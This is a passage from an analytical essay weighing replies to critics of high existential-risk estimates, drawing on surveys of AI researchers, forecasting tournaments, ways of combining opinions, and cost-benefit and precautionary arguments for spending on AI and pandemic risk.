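Much of the information Thorstad asks for isn't dangerous. Kaufman described two kinds of pandemic in public without explaining how to cause either. A defender of Ord's figure could likewise say roughly how likely an engineered pandemic is this century, how many people might survive a very bad one on remote islands or in bunkers, and why the survivors might never rebuild. Those estimates would give an attacker almost no help, and readers need them to judge whether the risk is 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000.

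## The reply that critics give too little weight to expert concern

A reader who can't judge Carlsmith's premises or Ord's biology can still ask what better-informed people think. Effective altruists often cite surveys of AI researchers for this reason. In steps, the argument is:

1. Many of the people who know AI best report a substantial risk that it will cause an existential catastrophe.
2. People who know less about a subject should move their credences towards those of people who know more.
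3. So an outsider who puts the risk near zero is overconfident.

This reply addresses Thorstad's second premise, because an expert's opinion can be evidence even when the expert can't write down all the reasons for it. But it only rules out figures near zero, and how close to zero they must be matters a lot.

### The same appeal from the other side

Critics also appeal to experts. Thorstad says that most biosecurity experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics. Elsewhere in his series, he wrote that experts widely believe this risk to be "quite low" and that it would be reasonable for others to follow them. Anyone who defers to experts on pathogens for this reason should also defer to them on AI, and vice versa.

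A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Thorstad had named only three sources: a group of health researchers at King's College, an expert panel that one of them convened, and a paper by David Sarpong and colleagues. These sources show that some experts are sceptical, but to show that most are, Thorstad would need to say how many experts there are and how many of them he had counted. The reader added that "quite low" could describe Ord's own 3.3%.

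The same reader accused Thorstad of quoting a forecasting tournament selectively. Thorstad reported that superforecasters had cut their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens from 0.1% to 0.01%, but omitted that the tournament's experts had raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. The complaint is fair, but the experts' figure is very weak evidence. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that it came from 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology. The essay also reports that their final estimates were 0.8% for a catastrophic engineered pandemic and 1% for extinction from one, which is inconsistent because any pandemic that causes extinction is also catastrophic.

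The superforecasters' 0.01% is also hard to assess. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the organisers put these questions only in side surveys that didn't ask for written reasons, because they worried that the reasons might contain dangerous information. At present neither Ord nor Thorstad can claim the support of most biosecurity experts.

### What AI researchers answered

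The evidence about AI is much better. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish on machine learning. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the survey of October 2023. They looked for everyone who had published at six leading venues the year before, wrote to 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each participant answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

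| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of participants put the chance at 10% or more. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is therefore not a fringe opinion among those who answered, and people outside effective altruism share the worry.

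The numbers themselves are less reliable. The second question describes a special case of the first, because if humanity dies out from an inability to control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction. A special case can't be more probable than the general one, yet the second question's median is twice as high. The most likely explanation is that the words "inability to control" brought a particular story to mind. One forum commenter doubts that most machine-learning researchers have a stable probability in mind for a survey to measure. The researchers' other answers give some support to this doubt. A majority called AI alignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

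The format of the answer may matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute showed college graduates examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the risk from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the percentages that others gave. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader wondered whether the median expert would give very different odds if asked this way. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, because most already had settled views. The reader replied that an effect "smaller than six orders of magnitude" could still be large.

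AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole-number percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that the researchers who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures, so there is no sign that further thought sharply lowers the estimates. This is a reasonable defence of the 5% figure, though only repeating the experiment with AI researchers would settle the matter.

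### The people who didn't answer

About 85% of the invited researchers didn't take part. One was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many took an "AI-doomer" point of view.

AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that activists flooded the survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject a little or very little, the median estimate was still 5%. However, people like Dietterich may have stayed away, and their estimates would presumably have been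 low.

Non-response could easily have inflated the median, but it can't account for all of the concern. On a related question that nearly all respondents answered, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share among the researchers would be about 41%, and the true median would be below 5%. Even if everyone who didn't respond would have said less than 5%, about 8% of the researchers, or more than 1,500 people, would still have said 5% or more.

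Selection can bias results far more when people choose for themselves whether to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, with a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The audience's median estimate before the event was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, and the paper attributes much of the gap to self-selection.

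A survey from University College London seems to contradict the AI Impacts results. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports 3,718 researchers' answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, against 10.6% for malicious use. But a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The survey is good evidence that most researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction. It doesn't reveal what probability they would give it. (AI Impacts also mentions a response rate of only 4% for a rival survey of about this size, apparently the same one.)

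### Experts against superforecasters

AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought domain experts together with superforecasters. The 169 participants made forecasts, wrote their reasons and argued in teams. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted the other participants' answers.

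"Extinction" in the tournament meant a population below 5,000. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute gives most of the medians below. Ord's figures include existential catastrophes of every kind and cover a period about 20 years longer, so they should be somewhat higher than the tournament's even if everyone agreed about the risks.

| Cause | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe in 100 years |
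|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 17% |

The experts' total is only just within the factor of three that Ord allowed himself, and the superforecasters' total is far outside it. But the superforecasters' 1% is still six times the 1 in 600 that Pierson and Gibert attributed to Thorstad, and it covers extinction alone. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times more likely than engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

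Individual answers varied enormously around these medians. Excluding a few participants who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter suggested that spending months debating existential risk with strangers is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but an odd choice for an academic, so the academics who took part were probably unusually open to strange ideas. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing how neural networks work doesn't help much in estimating the risk of nuclear war, so the estimates probably partly reflect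 a person's general outlook.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The researchers think this is consistent with people seeking confirmation of their existing beliefs when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. That may be right, but there is a more charitable reading. If the two sides disagree about whether very advanced systems will escape control, that gives them no reason to disagree about what will happen in the next two years, whichever side is right.

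Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median for extinction from AI was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. But that top fifth consisted of five people, so the difference is weak evidence against the experts' concern. Superforecasters did better on the same measure because they were good at predicting one another's answers, and they are a small group who often talk to each other.

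### Three years later

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and that individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk. These results undercut a popular reason for siding with the superforecasters, that they have earned trust on questions that can be checked.

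On AI, the experts did better than the superforecasters, although both groups underestimated how fast it would improve. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave an average probability of about 25% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters about 10%.

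The experts' better forecasts about AI may not make them more reliable about extinction, since they did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect more from their own fields, and for AI this happened to be right.

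The superforecasters' error about AI progress should still affect how people use their 0.38%. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and experts were asked to suppose that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the world as profoundly, would arrive by 2070. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. A reader who thinks such AI is very likely to arrive by 2070 should start from the higher figures. The superforecasters' 1% is still a tenth of Ord's estimate for AI.

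### The newest panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts several times a year. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers answers from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

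The panel's 10% and Ord's 1 in 10 measure different outcomes, because the panel's figure is for a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. In the 2022 tournament, experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was about a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and superforecasters' was less than a fifth. Applying those ratios to the panel's 10% gives an extinction risk of roughly 2%. This estimate is crude and leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which Ord counts, but it gives some idea of how much the definition matters.

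Another panel used a much lower threshold of harm. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks were more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes unless people acted within five years. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so someone could agree with all of those experts and still think Thorstad is right about extinction.

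Even the people who run these panels have made mistakes over small differences in wording. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its introduction to the standing panel after readers noticed that it had incorrectly presented a question that involved predicting other people's judgements.

### Signatures and resignations

In May 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other ...". But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that prominent researchers disagree dramatically about how large the risk is. The statement doesn't help to choose between these views, because it gives no probability. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, so someone could sign the statement while believing that Ord's figure for AI is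 a hundred times too high.

Some insiders have since given figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that some people saw this as calculated marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Coxon gave up his job, which is a lot to sacrifice for marketing. There is little reason to doubt that he and Hubinger mean what they say, but critics can accept that and still think the estimates are inflated.

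Hubinger's claim that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control is more useful than his 10% estimate. He is very well placed to know whether Anthropic has such a plan, and the claim bears directly on Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment. The 10% estimate also depends on how fast AI improves, what governments do and whether people could stop a system that went wrong, and he has much less of an advantage over outsiders on these questions.

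Published estimates from other well-known people cover almost the whole range. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, Elon Musk puts it at around 20%, and Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10–20%, but he also says that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Critics who defer to Hinton's expertise should presumably also accept his view of how unreliable these numbers are.

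### Who counts, and how many opinions there are

Nobody is an expert on human extinction the way a cardiologist is an expert on hearts. The people who build AI know what it can do now and may have a good sense of what is coming. But whether an AI system could overpower humanity also depends on military security, politics and how well societies cope with disasters, subjects in which a machine-learning researcher is an educated amateur.

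Limiting the experts to people who study AI risk worsens the self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor complained about. A survey in early 2021 covered researchers who worked on long-term AI questions at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. Of those surveyed, 91% gave at least a 10% chance that AI systems pursuing unintended goals would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. A forum commenter compared citing this result to citing philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, as evidence of what philosophers in general believe.

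The 2025 survey of AI experts found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. Supporters of the estimates can say that these experts are less concerned because they don't know the ideas. That may be true, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to learn them, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

There is also the matter of how many separate opinions a survey contains. If everyone's errors were independent, averaging 2,778 answers would cancel nearly all of them. But AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same famous colleagues. When any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ opinions is only as reliable as the average of

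$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 2,778 researchers are worth about ten independent people. Surveying another 20,000 would hardly help, because the number can never rise above $1/\rho$. The same applies to superforecasters, and to the biosecurity experts whom Thorstad cites.

### Turning many opinions into one

Suppose an outsider trusts four experts equally, and they put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The plain average is about 15%. Another common method is to turn each probability into odds, take the geometric mean of the odds (the fourth root of their product), and turn the result back into a probability. That gives about 3%.

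A plain average depends mostly on the estimates of the most worried experts, while the geometric method is also sensitive to very low estimates. If the most optimistic expert switched from 0.1% to one in a million, the plain average would hardly change, but the geometric method would give about 0.6%. If the expert at 50% were excluded, the plain average would fall to under 4%. The influence of high estimates also explains why the AI Impacts survey has a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% on the same question. A defender of Ord can quote the mean and a critic the median without either of them misreporting the survey.

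Neither method is correct in general. The plain average suits an outsider who thinks that one of the experts is right but has no idea which. If the experts started from the same prior and then saw different evidence, the outsider should instead combine the evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. The same four opinions can then yield almost any estimate, depending on the prior. They combine to about 52% with a shared prior of 1%, but to about 0.08% with a shared prior of 10%, because the higher prior implies that two of the experts saw strong evidence against the risk.

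### How far an outsider should move

Expert testimony is still useful, especially against very low estimates. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate of the risk from AI as 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000. If someone with that estimate grants a 1% chance that the median AI researcher is right to put the risk at 5%, that chance alone contributes 0.05%, a hundred times the original estimate. To stay at 1 in 200,000, they have to be more than 99.99% sure that the researchers are wrong, which is a lot of confidence in a field where specialists disagree this much.

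A critic who puts the risk at 1 in 600 has a smaller problem, but would also have to raise the estimate. Giving the researchers a 10% chance of being right would bring it to about 1 in 150. Thorstad could fairly reply that the researchers' 5% figure is rough and covers more than extinction, and give them less weight. But he can't reasonably give them no weight while asking other people to follow the biosecurity experts.

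The same calculation changes high estimates proportionally much less than low ones. If Ord gave 10% weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of AI risk, his own 10% would fall only to about 9%. This does little to support his estimate, since an estimate of 50% would fall only to about 45%, whether or not there was a good reason for it.

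## The reply that even a low risk warrants precaution

Some effective altruists answer critics like Thorstad by saying that the exact estimate hardly matters, because a much lower one would justify many of the same precautions. Someone who thinks Ord's 1 in 6 is a hundred times too high can still want governments to do much more to prevent catastrophes. Similarly, homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen, and few would cancel their policies if they learned that fires were rarer than they had thought.

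The modest form of this reply counts only people who are alive now or soon will be. It leaves out the vast number who might live in the far future, whose importance is a separate dispute.

### Agnosticism about the risk

Chappell calls himself an agnostic about existential risk because he doesn't know which way of estimating it is best. One could infer from humanity's long survival that the risk is low, or from the absence of visible aliens that something usually destroys intelligent species before they spread through space. One could also defer to the experts on each danger, or just judge the arguments. In an essay on this position, he says it would be rash to rely on any one of these, so he divides his credence among them.

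Methods that give higher risk estimates dominate the total, just as worried experts' estimates do when an outsider gives them some weight. Giving 10% credence to a method that puts the risk at 10% adds 1 percentage point to the total. Keeping the total below one in a million would require a credence in that method below 1 in 100,000.

Chappell concludes that any estimate from about 0.1% to 5% for the century is reasonable, and he leans towards 1%, though he admits that these are "basically made-up numbers". His range excludes Ord's 1 in 6 but includes the 1 in 600 that Pierson and Gibert suggested to Thorstad. He allows that better-informed people might reasonably hold a more extreme view in either direction. Still, dividing credence among methods doesn't protect an estimate from inflation. If the gloomy method's 10% should be 0.1%, its contribution to the overall estimate falls from 1% to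 0.01%.

Chappell argues that low risks can deserve attention, using a nuclear power plant as an example. He would trust that a given reactor had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime, but would still want it to have safety engineers. He thinks society should spend something on a global risk unless it can rule the risk out with extreme confidence, perhaps to below one in a million. The comparison is fair but limited, because engineers know how reactors fail and roughly how much each safeguard helps, while nobody knows this about superintelligent AI.

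### The basic argument for AI safety

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, later applied this reasoning to AI. His premises are roughly these:

1. It is only a matter of time before people develop superintelligent AI, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that they do so within five years.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards.
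3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people might gradually lose power to it.
4. Society shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to count.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

The 1% in the last premise is the probability that people build superintelligence, so the probability of catastrophe is lower. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the risk for the decade is 1 in 1,000. If "can't be confident" implies only a 1% chance, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Both are well above one in a million, so such weak premises are enough for Chappell's argument.

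An AI researcher who posts as fergusq rejected the first premise, arguing that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the prior for each is far below 1%. Fergusq didn't think that progress in language models was evidence that superintelligence was near. Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerating what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another century. Chappell replied that even in 1843 it would have been reasonable to give rapid progress a small chance while being 99% confident that progress would soon stall. He is right, and the progress of AI during 2026 has made a figure far below 1% per decade much harder to defend.

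David Mathers, another commenter, doubts that human-level AI will arrive within ten years, but calculated that the chance could still be high enough to worry about. A 25% chance over the next hundred years averages 2.5% per decade, and dividing that by five for the coming decade still leaves 0.5%. He conceded that 25% might be much too high.

Vasco Grilo questioned the second premise. He guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in 10 million, and he favoured some investigation and precautions but didn't think more were urgent. Chappell's argument can't persuade him, because Grilo's estimate is below even Chappell's threshold. Changing his mind would require evidence about the risk.

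### Insurance, precaution and Pascal's mugging

People who buy insurance weigh the size and probability of a loss against the price of protection. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives examples of people sensibly guarding against very unlikely losses. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airliners have more than one engine and pilots rehearse failures they will probably never face. Astronomers look for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. The essay proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold and argues that nobody should dismiss a risk above it merely for being small.

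A threshold like that needs to specify a time period. The essay roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who did it every day for seventy years would have nearly a one in five chance of being seriously injured.

The precautionary principle requires less evidence than insurance does. According to *Taking AI risks seriously*, a danger warrants precaution if it is plausible and potentially catastrophic, whereas people who say that something is safe have to prove it. That can be a good rule for the developer of a dangerous product. But it doesn't determine how much a government should spend, and it is an equally good argument against any precaution that could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

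In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward tomorrow. You don't believe it, but if the reward is large enough, multiplying it by the tiny probability you assign to the promise makes handing over your wallet seem worthwhile. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* suggests that people can reason tolerably well about a probability of 1 in 10,000 but mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion.

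The modest reply avoids the mugging because its stakes are limited to the roughly eight billion people alive today. A $10^{-20}$ chance of saving all of them is worth less than a billionth of one life, so a probability that small gives almost no reason to act.

In a comment on the essay about small probabilities, Chappell argued that a tiny probability is respectable if good evidence supports it, as with asteroids, and Pascalian if somebody more or less made it up. By that test, his own figures for existential risk are acceptable only because 1% isn't tiny. If critics forced him to lower the figure to one in a billion, he would have no solid evidence for that either. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to distinguish between very small probabilities, which can be a good reason to treat them as zero. So a defender can't keep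 answering critics by retreating to lower numbers.

### What a saved life would cost

Suppose a $10 billion programme removes a tenth of the risk to the world's eight billion people. If the risk is 0.1%, the programme saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Other figures for the risk give very different prices:

| Risk of everyone dying | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
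| 1 in 6 | 133 million | $75 |
| 1% | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 1 in 600 | 1.3 million | $7,500 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | $1.25 million |
| 1 in a million | 800 | $12.5 million |

Whether these prices are good value depends on how much the funder values a life and whose lives it counts. The US Department of Transportation values a life at about $11.8 million when it assesses safety rules. A government that valued everyone in the world at that rate would fund the programme at almost any risk above one in a million. If it counted only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, the price at a 0.1% risk would be about $300,000 per life, still far below $11.8 million.

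A donor has better alternatives. In 2022, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* cited an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that its recommended health charities could save a life for about $4,500. At that price, the $10 billion programme is worthwhile only if the risk is at least about 0.28%. The essay's estimate for work on AI safety, based on Ord's 1 in 10, is $375 per life. If Ord's figure is ten times too high, the cost rises to $3,750, still slightly less than the health charities', and if it is a hundred times too high, the cost rises to $37,500.

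The prices are also too low for someone who cares only about people alive today, because many of them will die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. Mathers thinks society should spend something on AI risk but gives his own money to animal welfare. These positions are consistent, since a government can have good reason to fund work that isn't the best use of a donor's next dollar.

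### The cost-benefit case for governments

Shulman and Thornley give the most detailed version of the modest reply in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

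They then propose a package of precautions, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. Their calculation for the United States goes as follows:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It lowers the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
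3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose the numbers behind this estimate to be unfavourable to their case. They find a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

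But their calculation starts from Ord's figures, so it can't show that the package would be worthwhile if those figures were badly inflated. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 worlds like this one. If the risk were 1 in 600 per century, only about 1 in 6,000 of those worlds would have a catastrophe to prevent that decade. Even on the favourable assumptions, if every risk and every reduction were a hundred times smaller, the benefits would be about a fifth of the cost.

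The package has better support than that suggests, because Thorstad's doubts are mainly about extinction, and a nuclear war could kill billions without causing it. Most of the money would also go to biosecurity, which Shulman and Thornley justify separately. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so it would be worth up to $32 billion a year to cut the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. If pandemics that bad come about once a century, that cut would remove a fifth of the risk. This argument is the most convincing part of their case and doesn't depend on Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

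AI has no comparable history of disasters. The package includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which on the unfavourable assumptions would pay for itself if it reduced the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. That is only 0.15% of the decade's AI risk if Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is right, and about 15% if his estimate is a hundred times too high.

### Can money reduce the risk?

All these calculations assume that spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley say they don't have room to defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points in full. The estimate of $375 per life for AI comes from an old guess by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%. It isn't clear whether that meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point. Fergusq thinks the money would achieve nothing, because nobody can research the safety of a technology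 that doesn't exist.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) shows that the amount worth spending depends heavily on the size of the risk. He counts only living people and values each life at $10 million. He assumes that half of the risk from AI is removable, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He finds that a country should spend 15.8% of its GDP each year on reducing the risk if it is 1% over the next ten years, 8.3% if it is 0.5%, and nothing if it is 0.1%.

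Spending falls to zero because the first dollar has to do more good than a dollar of ordinary consumption. By Jones's approximation, it fails to do so when

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years available, and $W$ is what people would pay to remove that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. A risk less than about a third of the one in the main case, or roughly 0.33%, would therefore justify no spending, and 1 in 600 is half of that.

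At a risk of 0.1%, Jones would spend nothing, while the $10 billion programme above looked like excellent value for a government. The difference comes mainly from assumptions about how much the money would reduce the risk. On Jones's assumptions, the first $10 billion would remove only about 0.01% of the risk, whereas the programme was assumed to remove 10%. There is little evidence for either figure. Jones also ran his model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

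*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that people should give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even at the low level of risk used to represent Yann LeCun's view. This result assumes that the sacrifice would eliminate the risk completely. It therefore estimates how much eliminating the risk would be worth, but doesn't show whether any amount of spending could do so.

Defenders answer that the spending doesn't have to achieve much. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill as suggesting that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that comes to $12,500 per life saved, the same as for the programme at a 0.1% risk. Their figure is also a guess, but Chappell asks first for investigation, and some research is worth funding just to find out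 whether the risk can be reduced. Fergusq's objection is too strong, since researchers can already study how AI agents misbehave, though it is less clear how much of what they learn will apply to superintelligence.

### What precautions cost

Precautions can also cause deaths. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger that it helps someone cause a biological catastrophe. The two cancel out if such catastrophes kill an average of 0.16% of people per year, or half of humanity every 320 years. Superforecasters' estimates imply a death rate 77 times lower, and domain experts' estimates imply one about four times lower. Ord's 1 in 30 would come to only about 0.03% a year even if every such catastrophe killed everyone. So even someone who accepted his figure would struggle to justify slowing science in general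 unless they gave great weight to future generations.

Delay can also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses work on more capable AI while its existing systems continue to pose some risk. If those systems carry a 0.01% risk per month and safety research makes no progress, a two-year pause adds about 0.24 percentage points of risk. The pause is worthwhile only if researchers learn enough during it to reduce the risk of later development by more than that. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that societies tend to overregulate new technologies, and that he can hardly name one that is clearly underregulated today. If he is right, people who campaign for more caution about AI may be adding to that overregulation.

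Shulman and Thornley largely avoid these objections, because vaccines, safer laboratories and wastewater monitoring don't require anyone to give up a useful technology. They also think that democratic governments shouldn't impose extreme burdens on the present generation for tiny reductions in existential risk. This is a good defense of research and monitoring, but it doesn't help people who want to stop the development of advanced AI.

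### Can 1% do the work of 10%?

Whether to stop can depend on the size of the figure. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the outset. People with little aversion to risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction. More cautious people would accept at most 2%, because extra consumption adds little to an already comfortable life. A cautious society should therefore go ahead if the risk is 1% and refuse if it is 10%.

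The answer changes again if AI also cures diseases. Jones finds that if AI halved mortality, even cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, because they don't care whether cancer or AI kills them. At that threshold, Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 wouldn't justify stopping either. Counting only living people makes the case for precaution easier to accept, but it also gives full weight to everyone who would die waiting for a cure.

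The best level of spending also depends on the risk estimate, though less sharply once the risk is well above the threshold. In Jones's model, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises it from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. Defenders can add that actual spending is so low that people should want more of it whether they put the risk at 1% or 10%. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, cites Jones's work to support a budget more than a thousand times larger. Fergusq objects that AI risk is no longer neglected, since large companies, universities and some governments now work on it. Even if spending is still far too low, people with different risk estimates would eventually disagree about when to stop raising it.

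The choice among risks changes as well. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one. Shulman and Thornley point out that preventing nuclear war therefore ranks higher for someone who wants to save people alive today than for someone focused on existential risk. Refuges for rebuilding civilisation rank much lower for someone who wants to save people alive today, because they would save only a small fraction of the present population. The modest reply may therefore support a different set of projects from the ones the movement funds.

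### Granting the charge for the sake of argument

Thorstad complains in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that people who argue from a "nontrivial probability" don't directly contest either of his premises. He was writing about claims of enormous future value, but the complaint applies here too. Chappell offers 1% without trying to show that the evidence supports it, and Shulman and Thornley take most of their probabilities from other sources.

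Chappell, Shulman and Thornley can reasonably answer that they were trying to settle a different question. Chappell says he wrote his basic argument for people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing at all. Shulman and Thornley say that their estimates needn't be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. This is a good argument against someone who refuses to think about a 1% risk. But Thorstad could accept some of these precautions based on his own rough estimate, without changing his mind about Ord's.

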